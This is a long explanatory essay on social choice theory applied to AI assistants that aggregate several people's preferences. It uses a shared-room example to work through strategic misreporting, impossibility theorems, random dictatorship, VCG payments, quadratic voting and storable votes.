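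People can also manipulate the product by misreporting their attitude to risk. Chloe is truly indifferent between the film and a 60% chance of quiet study, since 3 is 60% of 5. If she claims to be indifferent between the film and a 20% chance, the film counts as only 1 for her. With honest reports, no lottery gives a higher product than showing the film for certain. With her false report, a lottery with a one-in-three chance of quiet study, and the film otherwise, gives the highest product. Her true expected utility rises from 3 to 3.67.

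Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The country wants it high and the EU wants it low. If their utilities are t and 1 − t, the Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the utilities, sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more cautious about risk and has utility √t, the rule sets it at 1/3. The cautious country therefore gets a higher tariff by pretending not to mind risk, whatever the EU reports.

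Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that this holds generally when two people divide a single good. Each should claim to be as relaxed about risk as the rules allow, and the two then split the good equally, whatever their real attitudes to risk. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed the same game with several goods. According to Kıbrıs, the equilibria in which both people claim not to mind risk match a constrained version of the outcome if each started with half of everything and traded according to their true preferences.

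Lies about fallbacks are more worrying. If Ana and Ben are dividing £100, care only about the money and get nothing without a deal, the rule gives them £50 each. If Ana persuades the assistant that she has another offer worth £40, she gets £70. With a credible threat to cost Ben £100 if the talks fail, she gets the full £100. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar complaint about weights based on bargaining power, which they think come perilously close to "might makes right".

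### Whether altruists end up with less

So far each person's scores have described only their own evening. Suppose Ben cares about Chloe as much as about himself and adds her utilities to his own. His scores become 0 for the rehearsal, 8 for the film and 9 for quiet study. Under the 0–1 rule, quiet study now beats the film by 2.00 to 1.99.

Because of his kindness, Ben's own evening is worth 4 to him instead of 5. He may not mind, since he ranks quiet study first once he takes Chloe into account. Ana has a stronger complaint. She lost the film because the assistant counted Chloe's wishes twice, once in Chloe's report and once in Ben's.

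People can also gain by hiding that they care about others. If Chloe cares about Ben just as much and says so, her scores become 0, 8 and 9 as well, and the film wins by 2.28 to 2.00. If she pretends to be selfish, quiet study wins, and she prefers it to the film by 9 to 8 even when Ben's evening is included.

The assistant could count only what people want for themselves, which would give kind and selfish people the same say. This would also avoid the circularity that arises when two people care only about each other and neither wants anything for themselves. But it would disregard much of what people care about, such as how their children are doing.

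### Urgency instead of intensity

Thomas Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes subjective standards for comparing claims, which rest only on the preferences of the people affected, from objective ones. In his best-known example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. That doesn't make his claim to other people's help with the monument as strong as his claim to help getting enough to eat would be. Scanlon thinks people ordinarily judge urgency by objective standards, though he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

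An assistant that followed this approach would ask what each resident needs the room for. If Chloe has an exam on Monday and nowhere else to work, she might get the room however strongly Ana insists on rehearsing. Expensive hobbies would also count for much less. According to Cohen, Scanlon thinks people have no claim to compensation for expensive tastes, chosen or not, because such tastes are peripheral or idiosyncratic. People who have learned to want little would do better, since the assistant wouldn't rely on their wants. Sen's own proposal was similar. In *On G. A. Cohen’s “On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice”*, Robeyns recounts that Sen wanted to equalise "basic capabilities", or what people are able to do.

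The drawback is that somebody has to decide which needs are urgent. Scanlon explains in a later lecture, *The Status of Well-Being*, that theories of social choice usually treat people's preferences as sovereign because second-guessing them would be paternalistic. Ana may reasonably resent an assistant that decides music is a luxury.

People would also have a reason to pretend to be worse off than they are. Suppose the assistant favours the worse off by adding up the square roots of people's welfare levels. Raising someone from 9 to 12 then adds 0.46 to the total, while raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1. A person at 9 who convinces the assistant that they are at 1 more than doubles the weight it gives to the same 3-point gain.

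Need is at least easier to check than desire. Chloe's university can confirm the date of her exam, but nobody can confirm that Ana wants something ten times as much as Ben does. Checking can be intrusive, though, and Cohen mocks it by imagining an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether anyone is unusually happy today. It also doesn't catch people who create real needs for themselves, as Chloe would if she put off all her revision until Saturday.

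## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Adding scores, rescaling them and multiplying gains all gave somebody in the building a reason to misreport their preferences. In the early 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost any other rule would have done the same, and most of the exceptions are rules that nobody would want.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

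According to Conitzer and Walsh in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, the theorem shows that any rule for choosing one option from three or more must have at least one of three faults. It may be dictatorial, so that one particular person's favourite always wins. It may be imposing, so that some option can never win, whatever people report. If it is neither, it must be manipulable, meaning that in at least one situation somebody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

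One condition is that the rule can't use chance, so it has to settle ties in a fixed way. The other is that it must handle every possible combination of rankings, so the designer can't assume, for example, that anyone who loves band rehearsals hates quiet study.

Suppose each resident votes for one use of the room, the option with the most votes wins, and the assistant breaks ties in the order rehearsal, film, quiet study. Honest votes produce a three-way tie, so the band rehearses, which is Chloe's worst result. If she votes for the film instead, it wins by two votes to one, and she gets an evening she values at 3 rather than 0.

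*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) recounts a case of strategic voting in the Roman senate around 105 CE. The senate was split between acquitting, banishing and executing the accused in a murder trial. Pliny the Younger, who led the slightly larger group for acquittal, proposed a single three-way vote. The senators who wanted an execution feared an acquittal, so they voted for banishment. When critics of Jean-Charles de Borda's scoring system raised the same problem in the eighteenth century, he replied that his system was "only intended for honest men".

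Letting people express their preferences in more detail doesn't rule out strategic behaviour. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that when people's actions determine one of at least three possible outcomes without chance, and everyone has a best action regardless of what the others do, whatever their own preferences, one person must be a dictator. These actions could include giving scores out of ten, writing long messages to the assistant or attending every film night.

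### Choosing from a menu

For any given reports from Ana and Ben, each report Chloe could make leads to some result, and the set of those results is her menu. A rule is strategyproof if and only if everyone always gets their favourite item from their own menu. If an honest report gets Chloe her favourite, she can't do better by lying, but if it gets her anything else, she can. The menu depends only on other people's reports, so she can't enlarge it by changing her own.

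In the three-way vote, Chloe's menu contains the rehearsal and the film. Her honest vote gets her the rehearsal although she prefers the film, so the rule isn't strategyproof. The economists Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg used the idea of a menu in 1990, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

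Menus also give a short proof of the theorem for two people and three options. Suppose only Ana and Ben report, the rule is strategyproof, and it is *unanimous*, meaning that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Ana ranks the rehearsal first, the film second and quiet study third. Her report determines Ben's menu, which must include the rehearsal because it would win if he also ranked it first.

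The menu cannot contain only the rehearsal and quiet study, because Ana would then sometimes have a reason to lie. If Ben ranked the film first, quiet study second and the rehearsal last, he would get quiet study. But Ana prefers the film to quiet study, and she could have secured the film by ranking it first too. A similar argument, in which Ana swaps her second and third choices, rules out a menu of only the rehearsal and the film.

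Ben's menu must therefore contain either only Ana's favourite or all three options. A similar step shows that the same case must hold for all of Ana's reports. So either Ana is the dictator, because the menu always contains only her favourite, or Ben is, because it always contains all three options.

Gibbard instead used Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. Arrow had shown that a method must be a dictatorship if it always turns people's rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, outlines how Gibbard used a strategyproof rule to construct a method that meets these conditions, so the rule must be a dictatorship too.

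### Why stated intensity can't count

Ana multiplied her scores by ten to try to win the room. If the menu is fixed, this does not help her, because her favourite item does not change. Under a strategyproof rule, the overall size of her scores therefore cannot affect the outcome.

An assistant that doesn't use chance in its decisions can avoid rewarding exaggeration only if it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Given a menu of definite options, Ana picks the one she likes best, however much she prefers it to the others. In the vote between A and B, a supporter of B with 9 points at stake makes the same choice from any menu as one with 1 point at stake.

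Lotteries give intensity a way back in. Suppose Chloe alone chooses between the film for certain and a coin toss between quiet study and the rehearsal. The film is worth 3 to her and the coin toss 2.5, so she takes the film. If the film were worth only 2 to her, she would take the coin toss, even though her ranking of the three options would be the same. The rule is strategyproof, and it responds to how strongly she prefers one option to another compared with a third. (It still can't tell whether she feels everything ten times as strongly as Ana.)

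Of course, this rule ignores Ana and Ben. It also never offers quiet study for certain, even if all three residents want it.

### Rules that use chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that when people submit rankings without ties and the rule may use a lottery, every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of *unilateral* rules, in which only one person's ballot affects the result, and *duple* rules, in which only two options can win. Gibbard called his own examples of such rules unattractive.

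One example is *random dictatorship*, which draws one ballot at random and picks the option ranked first on it. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter gets whatever they ranked first. In the shared room, each option has a one-in-three chance of being picked, so expected welfare is 8.67, compared with 11 for the film.

Another example is to draw two options from the hat and hold a majority vote between them. In the room, the film beats both of its rivals and quiet study beats the rehearsal. The film therefore wins with probability two-thirds and quiet study with probability one-third, for an expected welfare of 10.33. That welfare is much higher, but even if all three residents ranked the film first, it would have a one-in-three chance of not being drawn.

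Gibbard showed that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship if it never picks an option when everyone prefers another. A random dictatorship can still waste welfare. The draw is worth 3 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 2.67 to Chloe, while the film for certain is worth 3, 5 and 3, so switching to the film would help Ben and Chloe and hurt nobody. The only strategyproof rules that always avoid this kind of waste make one fixed person the dictator.

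These results are about rankings, but the mixture theorem also applies when an assistant asks for intensities as scores from 0 to 10. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the theorem to any finite set of possible actions, which includes such scores. Chloe's choice between the film and the coin toss is of the unilateral type.

Aanund Hylland then proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that a strategyproof and unanimous rule must be a random dictatorship even if people report exact utilities. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, which starts with two people. Suppose Ben likes the film best but likes the rehearsal, Ana's favourite, almost as much. He could get the rehearsal for certain by ranking it first, as Ana does. His honest report must therefore get him something almost as good,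 so nearly all the probability must be on the film and the rehearsal. Ana wants as much of it as possible on the rehearsal, whether she feels strongly or not. If one way of reporting her feelings got her more, she would always use it, so her intensity can't affect the split. The rest of the proof extends this to other preferences, and then to larger groups by first treating two people as one person with a single report.

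Dutta and colleagues give an example of how bad random dictatorship can be. A thousand people each have a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, which random dictatorship never picks. If each person values their favourite at 10, the shared second choice at 9 and everything else at 0, random dictatorship yields a total welfare of 10, while the second choice would yield 9,000.

Random dictatorship does less damage in the vote between A and B. A wins with probability 51% and B with 49%, the same odds as under Nash's rule, so expected welfare is about 242, compared with 51 under majority rule and 441 under the best choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model of AI training, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The worst cases involve a few people with very strong preferences and a large majority with weak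 opposing ones. They also tested the rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The losses were limited because none of the four datasets had that pattern.

Drawing lots may also be more acceptable for a chatbot than for a parliament. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models' responses are already somewhat random. They suggest that varying the answer to a controversial question may be fairer than always giving the same one, which would inevitably leave something out.

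### Options along a line

Strategyproof rules can do much better if people's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be put in an order such that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The preferences about the room are single-peaked when the options are ordered from loud to quiet (rehearsal, film, quiet study), because nobody ranks the film last. Ana's favourite is at one end, Chloe's is at the other, and Ben's is in the middle.

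The assistant can then ask for everyone's favourite and pick the median, which is the film. Chloe can't gain by lying, because any report on her own side of the film leaves the median unchanged, and claiming to love rehearsals would move it further from her favourite. The median also beats every other option in a majority vote.

The economist Hervé Moulin described a family of such rules in 1980. Each takes the median of a set containing people's ideals and fixed numbers that the designer chooses in advance. Renault and Trannoy's formula for the outcome of an averaging contest belongs to this family. An assistant could therefore ask raters for their ideals and apply the formula. The result would be the same as if they had all exaggerated, but everyone could report honestly.

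The median still does not depend on how strongly people feel. If Ana feels everything three times as strongly as her neighbours, the rehearsal is best for the group, but the median remains the film.

It also relies on everyone's preferences fitting the same line. Suppose Chloe can study through a rehearsal with earplugs in, but finds films too distracting. She now ranks quiet study first, the rehearsal second and the film last. If she reports honestly, the median is the film. If she claims to like the rehearsal best, two of the three reports are for the rehearsal, and it wins. No other order would help, because each option is now somebody's last choice. Conitzer and Walsh note that an organiser could reject ballots that don't fit the line, but this would just force people like Chloe to lie.

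Most choices about how an AI system should behave involve more than one dimension, such as caution, brevity and friendliness. Dutta and colleagues cite their own result that, for choices with two or more continuous dimensions, only random dictatorships are strategyproof and unanimous, even if everyone has a single ideal point and smoothly curved preferences around it. Narrower assumptions allow other strategyproof rules. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people can vote separately on each question the system will face, but the rule reduces their reports to yes or no so that they can't gain by exaggerating.

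*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) studies a different restriction, in which the number of voters is odd and some option always beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. The rule that picks this option is then strategyproof, and so is any random mixture of this rule and dictatorships. Among rules that make each option certain to win under at least one set of reports, no others are strategyproof. The version with the earplugs has no such option, because the rehearsal beats the film, the film beats quiet study and quiet study beats the rehearsal.

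### Two options at a time

An assistant could also narrow the list to two options and hold a majority vote. This is strategyproof, but like the vote between A and B, it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences.

The assistant can account for how strongly voters feel if it learns this from a source other than their own reports. For example, it could require A to get 60 votes out of 100 because past experience suggests that A's opponents usually have more to lose. The vote would still be strategyproof, since voting for A can never make A less likely to win. But the assistant can't set the threshold according to how upset the voters say they are without losing this property.

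The shortlist can't depend on the voters' reports either. Suppose the assistant adds up the residents' scores and puts the top two options to a vote. With honest scores, the film (11) and quiet study (9) make the shortlist, and the film wins the vote. But Chloe, who prefers quiet study to the film and likes the rehearsal least, can score the rehearsal 3 and the film 0. The totals become 9 for the rehearsal, 9 for quiet study and 8 for the film. The film is eliminated, and quiet study beats the rehearsal by two votes to one.

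### Settling for less than strategyproofness

Strategyproofness has to hold for every possible person, but a designer might settle for protection against most of them. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studies rules that only some people can manipulate. One such rule picks the option that more than half the voters rank first, if there is one. Otherwise, it draws at random from all the options that at least one voter ranks first.

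With three options, nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule if the gap between their first and second choices is at least as large as the gap between their second and third. Ana just qualifies, with two gaps of 3. Chloe doesn't, because her gaps are 2 and 3, and she can gain by misreporting. An honest report gives her the random draw, worth 2.67, while naming the film as her first choice makes it the majority choice, worth 3. Lederer also proves a limit on rules that never pick an option when everyone prefers another. Such a rule can improve only a little on random dictatorship if it must also prevent gains from misreporting by the people who most need a compromise, those nearly indifferent between their top two options.

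Limited precision also helps a little. Dutta and colleagues show that other strategyproof rules exist if people can't have arbitrarily small differences in utility between options. But as the smallest permitted difference shrinks, any sequence of such rules that converges approaches a random dictatorship.

A designer could also require only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given what they expect of others. Kim's rule meets this requirement, so it can use intensities without contradicting Hylland. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, prove that an incentive-compatible rule that meets a continuity condition can use only people's rankings. Rules like Kim's may therefore have to react abruptly to small changes in reported preferences.

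Large groups also weaken the incentive to exaggerate, but some incentive remains as long as one person's report can change the outcome. Many small exaggerations can add up.

### Rankings instead of winners

Sometimes an assistant needs to produce a whole ranking, such as a list of job applicants for a hiring committee or of films for a household. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that ranking leaves little more room for compromise than choosing a single winner, even though a ranking contains more information.

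One way to measure how far a ranking is from what a person wants is to count the pairs of options it orders differently than they would. A rule is strategyproof in this sense if nobody can bring the result closer to their true ranking by submitting a false one. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule treats all voters alike and respects every preference they all share. The same is true with four options if the number of voters is a multiple of four. A computer search found the core of the proof, which takes more than 20 pages to write out, and a proof-checking program verified the theorem.

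With three options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof if ties are broken suitably. It picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs in total. For the room, it gives film, quiet study, rehearsal. Chloe disagrees with one pair in that ranking, and she can't reduce that number by lying. But if the residents care only about which option comes first, because only one can have the room, the older theorem applies again. Chloe could rank quiet study first, rehearsal second and film third. That would produce a tie between three rankings, one of which has quiet study, her first choice, at the top.

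Lederer also measures how much people can gain by lying. Here, a person's utility is the number of pairs of options that the result ranks the way they do, and the *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply that utility. For the Kemeny rule with ten options, the ratio is between 35 and 45. For rules that award points by position, it has no limit, because a lie can raise some voters' utility from zero to a positive number. The best rule he found orders the options by the worst position that any voter gives them, and its ratio with ten options is 8. These ratios describe the worst case, not the typical one.

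### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't establish how often people could gain by lying, whether they notice the chance, or whether they take it. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons people might not lie, then quotes a reply that ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence".

Lying can also be risky if other people have the same idea, because too many like-minded voters may abandon their favourite at once and end up with something worse. But Slinko and White (2008) prove in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* that every non-dictatorial rule under which at least three options can win sometimes gives a voter a *safe* lie. Such a lie may help the voter and can't leave them worse off, however many voters with similar preferences join in.

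Conitzer and Walsh describe a large literature on how hard it is to work out which lie to tell. Under many rules, a simple procedure quickly finds a successful lie. Under some others, including the one that repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, finding one is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case once there are many options. That difficulty wouldn't prevent lying in the shared room, because there are only six ways to rank three options and Chloe could try them all.

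Lying is not always harmful. When Chloe voted for the film to avoid the rehearsal, she raised welfare from 6 to 11. Conitzer and Walsh still see several reasons to worry. A popular option may lose because everyone expects it to, and nobody will find out how popular it was. People who know less about how others will vote have less influence. Voting tactically also takes effort that people could have spent on something else.

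Finally, the theorems assume that making a report takes no effort and carries no penalty, and that people care only about which option wins. Someone who dislikes lying enough will report honestly even if the rule is manipulable.

Payments also change the problem, because an outcome then consists of an option and an amount of money for each person. A designer can reasonably assume that everyone would rather pay less, which rules out many of the preferences that the proofs depend on. Chloe's menu might include the film for free and quiet study for £5, and her choice will depend on how much she wants to study.

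## Making strong claims costly: payments, vote budgets and repeated decisions

If Chloe has to pay for quiet study, the assistant can get some idea of how much she wants it from how much she is willing to pay. But the right price is hard to set. She will still exaggerate if it is too low, and if it is too high, she will give up evenings that matter more to her than to anybody else.

### Charging people for the loss they cause

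The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism* charges each person exactly what their presence costs the others. The assistant asks everyone to value each option in money and picks the option x* with the highest total. Person i then pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*),

where vⱼ(x) is the value that person j reports for option x. The first term is the most the others could have had without person i, and the second is what they get from the chosen option.

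Suppose a point of utility is worth £1 to each resident. If everyone reports honestly, the assistant shows the film. Without Ana, it would have chosen quiet study, which is worth 9 points to Ben and Chloe together. The film gives them 8, so Ana pays the £1 difference. Ben and Chloe pay nothing, because in each case the other two could not have done better than the film.

The same calculation gives every resident a menu with prices.

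| | Rehearsal (R) | Film (F) | Quiet study (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays | £9 | £1 | £0 |
| Ben pays | £0 | £0 | £1 |
| Chloe pays | £2 | £0 | £4 |

Chloe can still get quiet study by scoring the film 0, but she would pay £4 for an evening worth 5 to her and end up with 1, instead of the 3 she would get by scoring honestly. If Ana multiplies her scores by ten, she gets her rehearsal but pays £9, which leaves her with −3 instead of 2.

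To see why no other lie works, write out what person i ends up with, where uᵢ is their true utility:

uᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*) − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x).

Person i can't change the last term, which depends only on the others' reports. The first two terms add up to the total that the assistant maximises when person i is honest. A lie can only make the assistant maximise something else, so it never leaves person i better off, whether or not the others are honest.

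William Vickrey proposed the pricing rule for auctions in 1961. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that economists largely ignored it for a decade. Edward Clarke then found a version for public decisions, which Tideman and Tullock described and developed in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*. Theodore Groves found the wider family of payments that includes Clarke's. *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms through Neural Networks* (2018) explains that a Groves payment can replace the first term of the formula with any amount that depends only on other people's reports.

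The payments also help with utility monsters. Somebody who truly values the rehearsal at £60 will pay £9 for it, but somebody who is pretending won't. The payments also remove the benefit of cultivating a dislike. If Chloe trained herself to get nothing from films, she would now pay £4 for quiet study and be left with a net benefit of £1, which is less than the £3 she used to get from the film. Nobody can gain by coming to like an option less, because the prices on their menu stay the same.

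### Money, refunds and collusion

The argument for honesty assumes that each person's utility is the value of the chosen option minus the payment. Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, objects that this is false for non-monetary goods, and that Clarke's version gives wealthier voters too much influence. Suppose Ana is rich enough that she would give £3 for a point of utility, while Ben and Chloe would still give £1. Her wealth triples the weight of her utilities, so her honest report is £18 for the rehearsal, £9 for the film and nothing for quiet study. The totals are £18, £17 and £9, so the band rehearses. Everyone has reported honestly, but welfare before payments is 6, compared with 11 for the film.

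Pivato suggests grouping people by wealth and replacing the tax with a "stochastic" one, which varies the chance of a fixed fine instead of its size. Doubling a fine may more than double how much it hurts, but doubling the chance of a fixed fine exactly doubles the expected loss.

Rich Ana pays £9 for her rehearsal, which would more than make up for the 8 points that Ben and Chloe lose by missing the film. But the assistant can't simply give them the money, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate again. If the assistant splits Ana's £1 between her neighbours in the earlier case, where a point is worth £1 to everyone, Ben can gain by claiming that quiet study is worth £5.90 to him instead of £4. The film still wins, by £11 to £10.90, but Ana's bill rises to £2.90 and Ben's half of it rises from 50p to £1.45.

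Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that this problem is general. If people's valuations can vary enough, no rule with payments can meet three conditions at once: being strategyproof, always picking the option with the highest total, and keeping all the money within the group. *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids For Allocation of a Divisible Good* (2016) states the theorem in roughly this form. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) gives the reason: only Groves payments satisfy the first two conditions, and in many settings no Groves payment satisfies the third.

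The residents could burn the money or give it to strangers. They could also pick a neighbour at random, ignore that person's scores and give them the money. This keeps everyone honest, but if they picked Ana, the group would choose quiet study and lose 2 points of welfare. One person's scores matter less in a large group, and *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) finds that the theorem is not too restrictive when there are many people.

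Another option is to charge Ana for the average harm done by a report like hers, rather than the actual harm on the day. Ben can't affect that average, so receiving the money gives him no reason to exaggerate. Honesty is then the best choice only on average, and only if people have accurate beliefs about each other. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that this approach also can't, in general, guarantee that everyone will want to take part.

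Collusion is harder to prevent. In the earlier vote, 51 people prefer A by £1 each and 49 prefer B by £9 each. A single supporter of A who claims £1,000 would win but pay £391 for a gain of £1. If two supporters each claim £1,000, A wins by £2,049 to £441, and neither pays anything because A would still have won if either one had abstained. Their claims reverse the decision and reduce welfare from £441 to £51. One person with two accounts could do the same.

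VCG payments therefore suit a few identifiable organisations with money at stake better than they suit flatmates. Sun and colleagues have designed related payments for groups that train a shared language model.

### Votes that cost more the more you buy

*Quadratic voting* uses simpler prices, which don't depend on anyone's reports. In a choice between two options, people buy votes for the one they prefer, and v votes cost v², so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces the idea back through Clarke and Groves to Vickrey.

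The case for squaring takes two lines. If each extra vote raises a side's chance of winning by q, it is worth q × u to somebody who would gain u from winning. When a person already has v votes, buying slightly more costs 2v per vote, so they stop at

v = q × u / 2.

If q is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the vote totals rank the options by welfare. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, point out that only a quadratic cost has this property. With a flat price per vote, anyone who found one vote worth buying would want as many as possible. If the cost rises faster than the square of the number of votes, strong preferences count for too little. Suppose 20 people prefer B by 9 points and 80 prefer A by 1. Quadratic voting picks B by 180 to 80, in units of q/2. If v votes cost v³, people would buy in proportion to the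 square root of u, and A would win by 80 to 60.

The argument fails when people disagree about q. In the vote with 51 supporters of A and 49 of B, suppose B's supporters are so sure of winning that they think an extra vote is only a tenth as likely to matter as A's supporters think it is. Each of them will then buy 0.9 votes for every vote an A supporter buys, and B will lose by 51 to 44.1.

Lalley and Weyl show that q isn't quite equal across voters, even when they are all perfectly rational. When opinion leans one way and the result switches sharply between the options, nearly everyone buys a tiny number of votes, so the winning side's total lead stays modest however large the electorate is. A person with extreme views on the losing side may then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The majority buys just enough votes to make this worthwhile only for people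 at the very edge of the range of opinion. The chance that the electorate contains such an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to its size. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss of welfare approaches zero as the electorate grows, but their theorem doesn't show that the loss is small for a group of three flatmates.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of quadratic voting that returns each person's payment to the others in equal shares. Green and Laffont's theorem doesn't forbid this, because quadratic voting isn't strategyproof. The best number of votes depends on what a person expects others to do. Georgescu and colleagues also prove that with several options, a voter sometimes gains by giving more votes to another option than to their real favourite.

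They regard collusion as the most serious weakness. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but two people who buy five each pay only 50 in total. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each care about a different project. If each spends half their tokens on the other's project, both projects get about 1.41 times as many votes for the same total spending. One person can also get ten times as many votes by splitting a fixed sum across 100 accounts, which is a particular problem in blockchain systems that don't verify identity.

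### Credits instead of cash

Giving everyone the same number of *credits* to spend only on votes removes the advantage of wealth. But it also brings back an earlier problem, because unspent credits are worthless. In a single choice between two options, everybody spends all their credits and the result is a majority vote. In a single choice among several options, the budget fixes the sum of the squares of each person's votes. This is the same as variance normalisation, and Chloe can get round it in the same way.

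Credits become useful when they cover several decisions. Take the two votes from before, in which 51 people prefer A by 1 point and C by 9, while the other 49 prefer B by 9 and D by 1. Everyone gets 82 credits. If people think votes matter equally in both decisions, they use 81 credits to buy nine votes in the one they care about most and the last credit to buy one vote in the other. B wins by 441 to 51 and C wins by 459 to 49, the best result in each case. Somebody who pretends to care a lot about both decisions can get only about 6.4 votes in each.

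*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) applies the same idea to a committee that meets repeatedly. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it, so a member who abstains at one meeting can cast two votes at the next. Casella proposed the system with the European Union in mind, where countries want to prevail on matters of fundamental interest without having a veto over everything.

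Casella analyzes a case with two members and two meetings, in which members don't know how strongly they will feel next time. They cast all their remaining votes at the last meeting, so their only decision is whether to vote at the first. They do best to vote if the issue matters more than average and save the vote otherwise, though the threshold is slightly lower if they discount the future. Suppose intensities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ordinary votes and a coin toss for ties, each member gets their way three times in four. With storable votes, a member who feels strongly at the first meeting gets their way there seven times in eight, and one who feels mildly gets it five times in eight. Over the two meetings, storable votes close three-eighths of the gap in expected welfare between ordinary voting and always making the best choice.

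Members don't need to calculate precisely. In this example, if they give both meetings equal weight, any cut-off between the extremes does better than ordinary voting. In laboratory experiments, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, found efficiency close to the theoretical prediction even though people didn't follow the equilibrium strategies. With more than two members, storable votes can sometimes do worse than ordinary voting, but Casella's analysis suggests storable votes will still do better if the committee is large enough, opinions aren't too polarised or there are many meetings.

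### When nobody can call everything urgent

In the simplest example in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005), two people choose between a and b. Each prefers one option by 1 or 2 points, and all four possibilities are equally likely. They disagree half the time, and in half of those disagreements one person cares more than the other. If the rule favoured whoever claimed 2 points, both would always claim 2, so they can do no better than vote and toss a coin when they disagree.

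Now suppose they face two such decisions and each may claim 2 points on only one. Where they claim the 2 points effectively shows which decision they care about more, and they have no reason to lie about that. With K decisions, each person must announce "a by 2", "a by 1", "b by 1" and "b by 2" exactly K/4 times each, and the rule treats every announcement as true. Somebody who swapped a strong claim with a weak one would win more often on the decision they care about less.

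The quotas sometimes force people to lie, because their preferences may not divide exactly into quarters. A person who is as truthful as possible must misstate their preferences in about 7 of 100 decisions on average, or about 70 of 10,000 (0.7%). Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions, K, grows, the share of forced lies shrinks roughly as 1/√K, and every equilibrium approaches the results the designer wanted. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) had to loosen one bound in the 2007 paper, but the theorem still holds.

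The theorem applies to trade as well as voting. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had shown that when a buyer and a seller privately know what an object is worth to them, no rule can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens while also balancing its budget, keeping both sides honest and leaving both willing to take part. Linking many such sales comes close to meeting all these conditions. A seller who values nearly all the objects highly may still expect to lose overall, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let people withdraw from the whole package, but not from individual sales.

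Linking decisions also resists collusion better than VCG does. It assumes that people's preferences are independent, so if a group's announcements correlate suspiciously with another person's, the rule replaces the group's announcements with random ones.

The method has two demanding conditions. The designer must know in advance how often each person will have each kind of want, and each person's wants must be independent from one decision to the next. The method also doesn't show whether Ana feels more strongly than Ben, because each of them compares only their own wants. The designer has to decide separately how much Ana's strong claims should count relative to Ben's.

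### A yearly budget of strong claims

An assistant for the shared room could apply the idea by giving each resident 13 strong claims a year, enough for a quarter of the Saturdays. Every week, residents name the option they want and may mark it as a strong claim, which earns it two points instead of one. The assistant picks the option with the most points. If Ana insists that every rehearsal is vital and uses a strong claim each week, she runs out by the end of March, and Chloe can still make a strong claim before her exams in June.

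This is cruder than Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule. With three options, a resident may still back a second choice to stop something worse, as Chloe did when she voted for the film. But a resident who calls that choice urgent uses up a claim they could have saved for another week.

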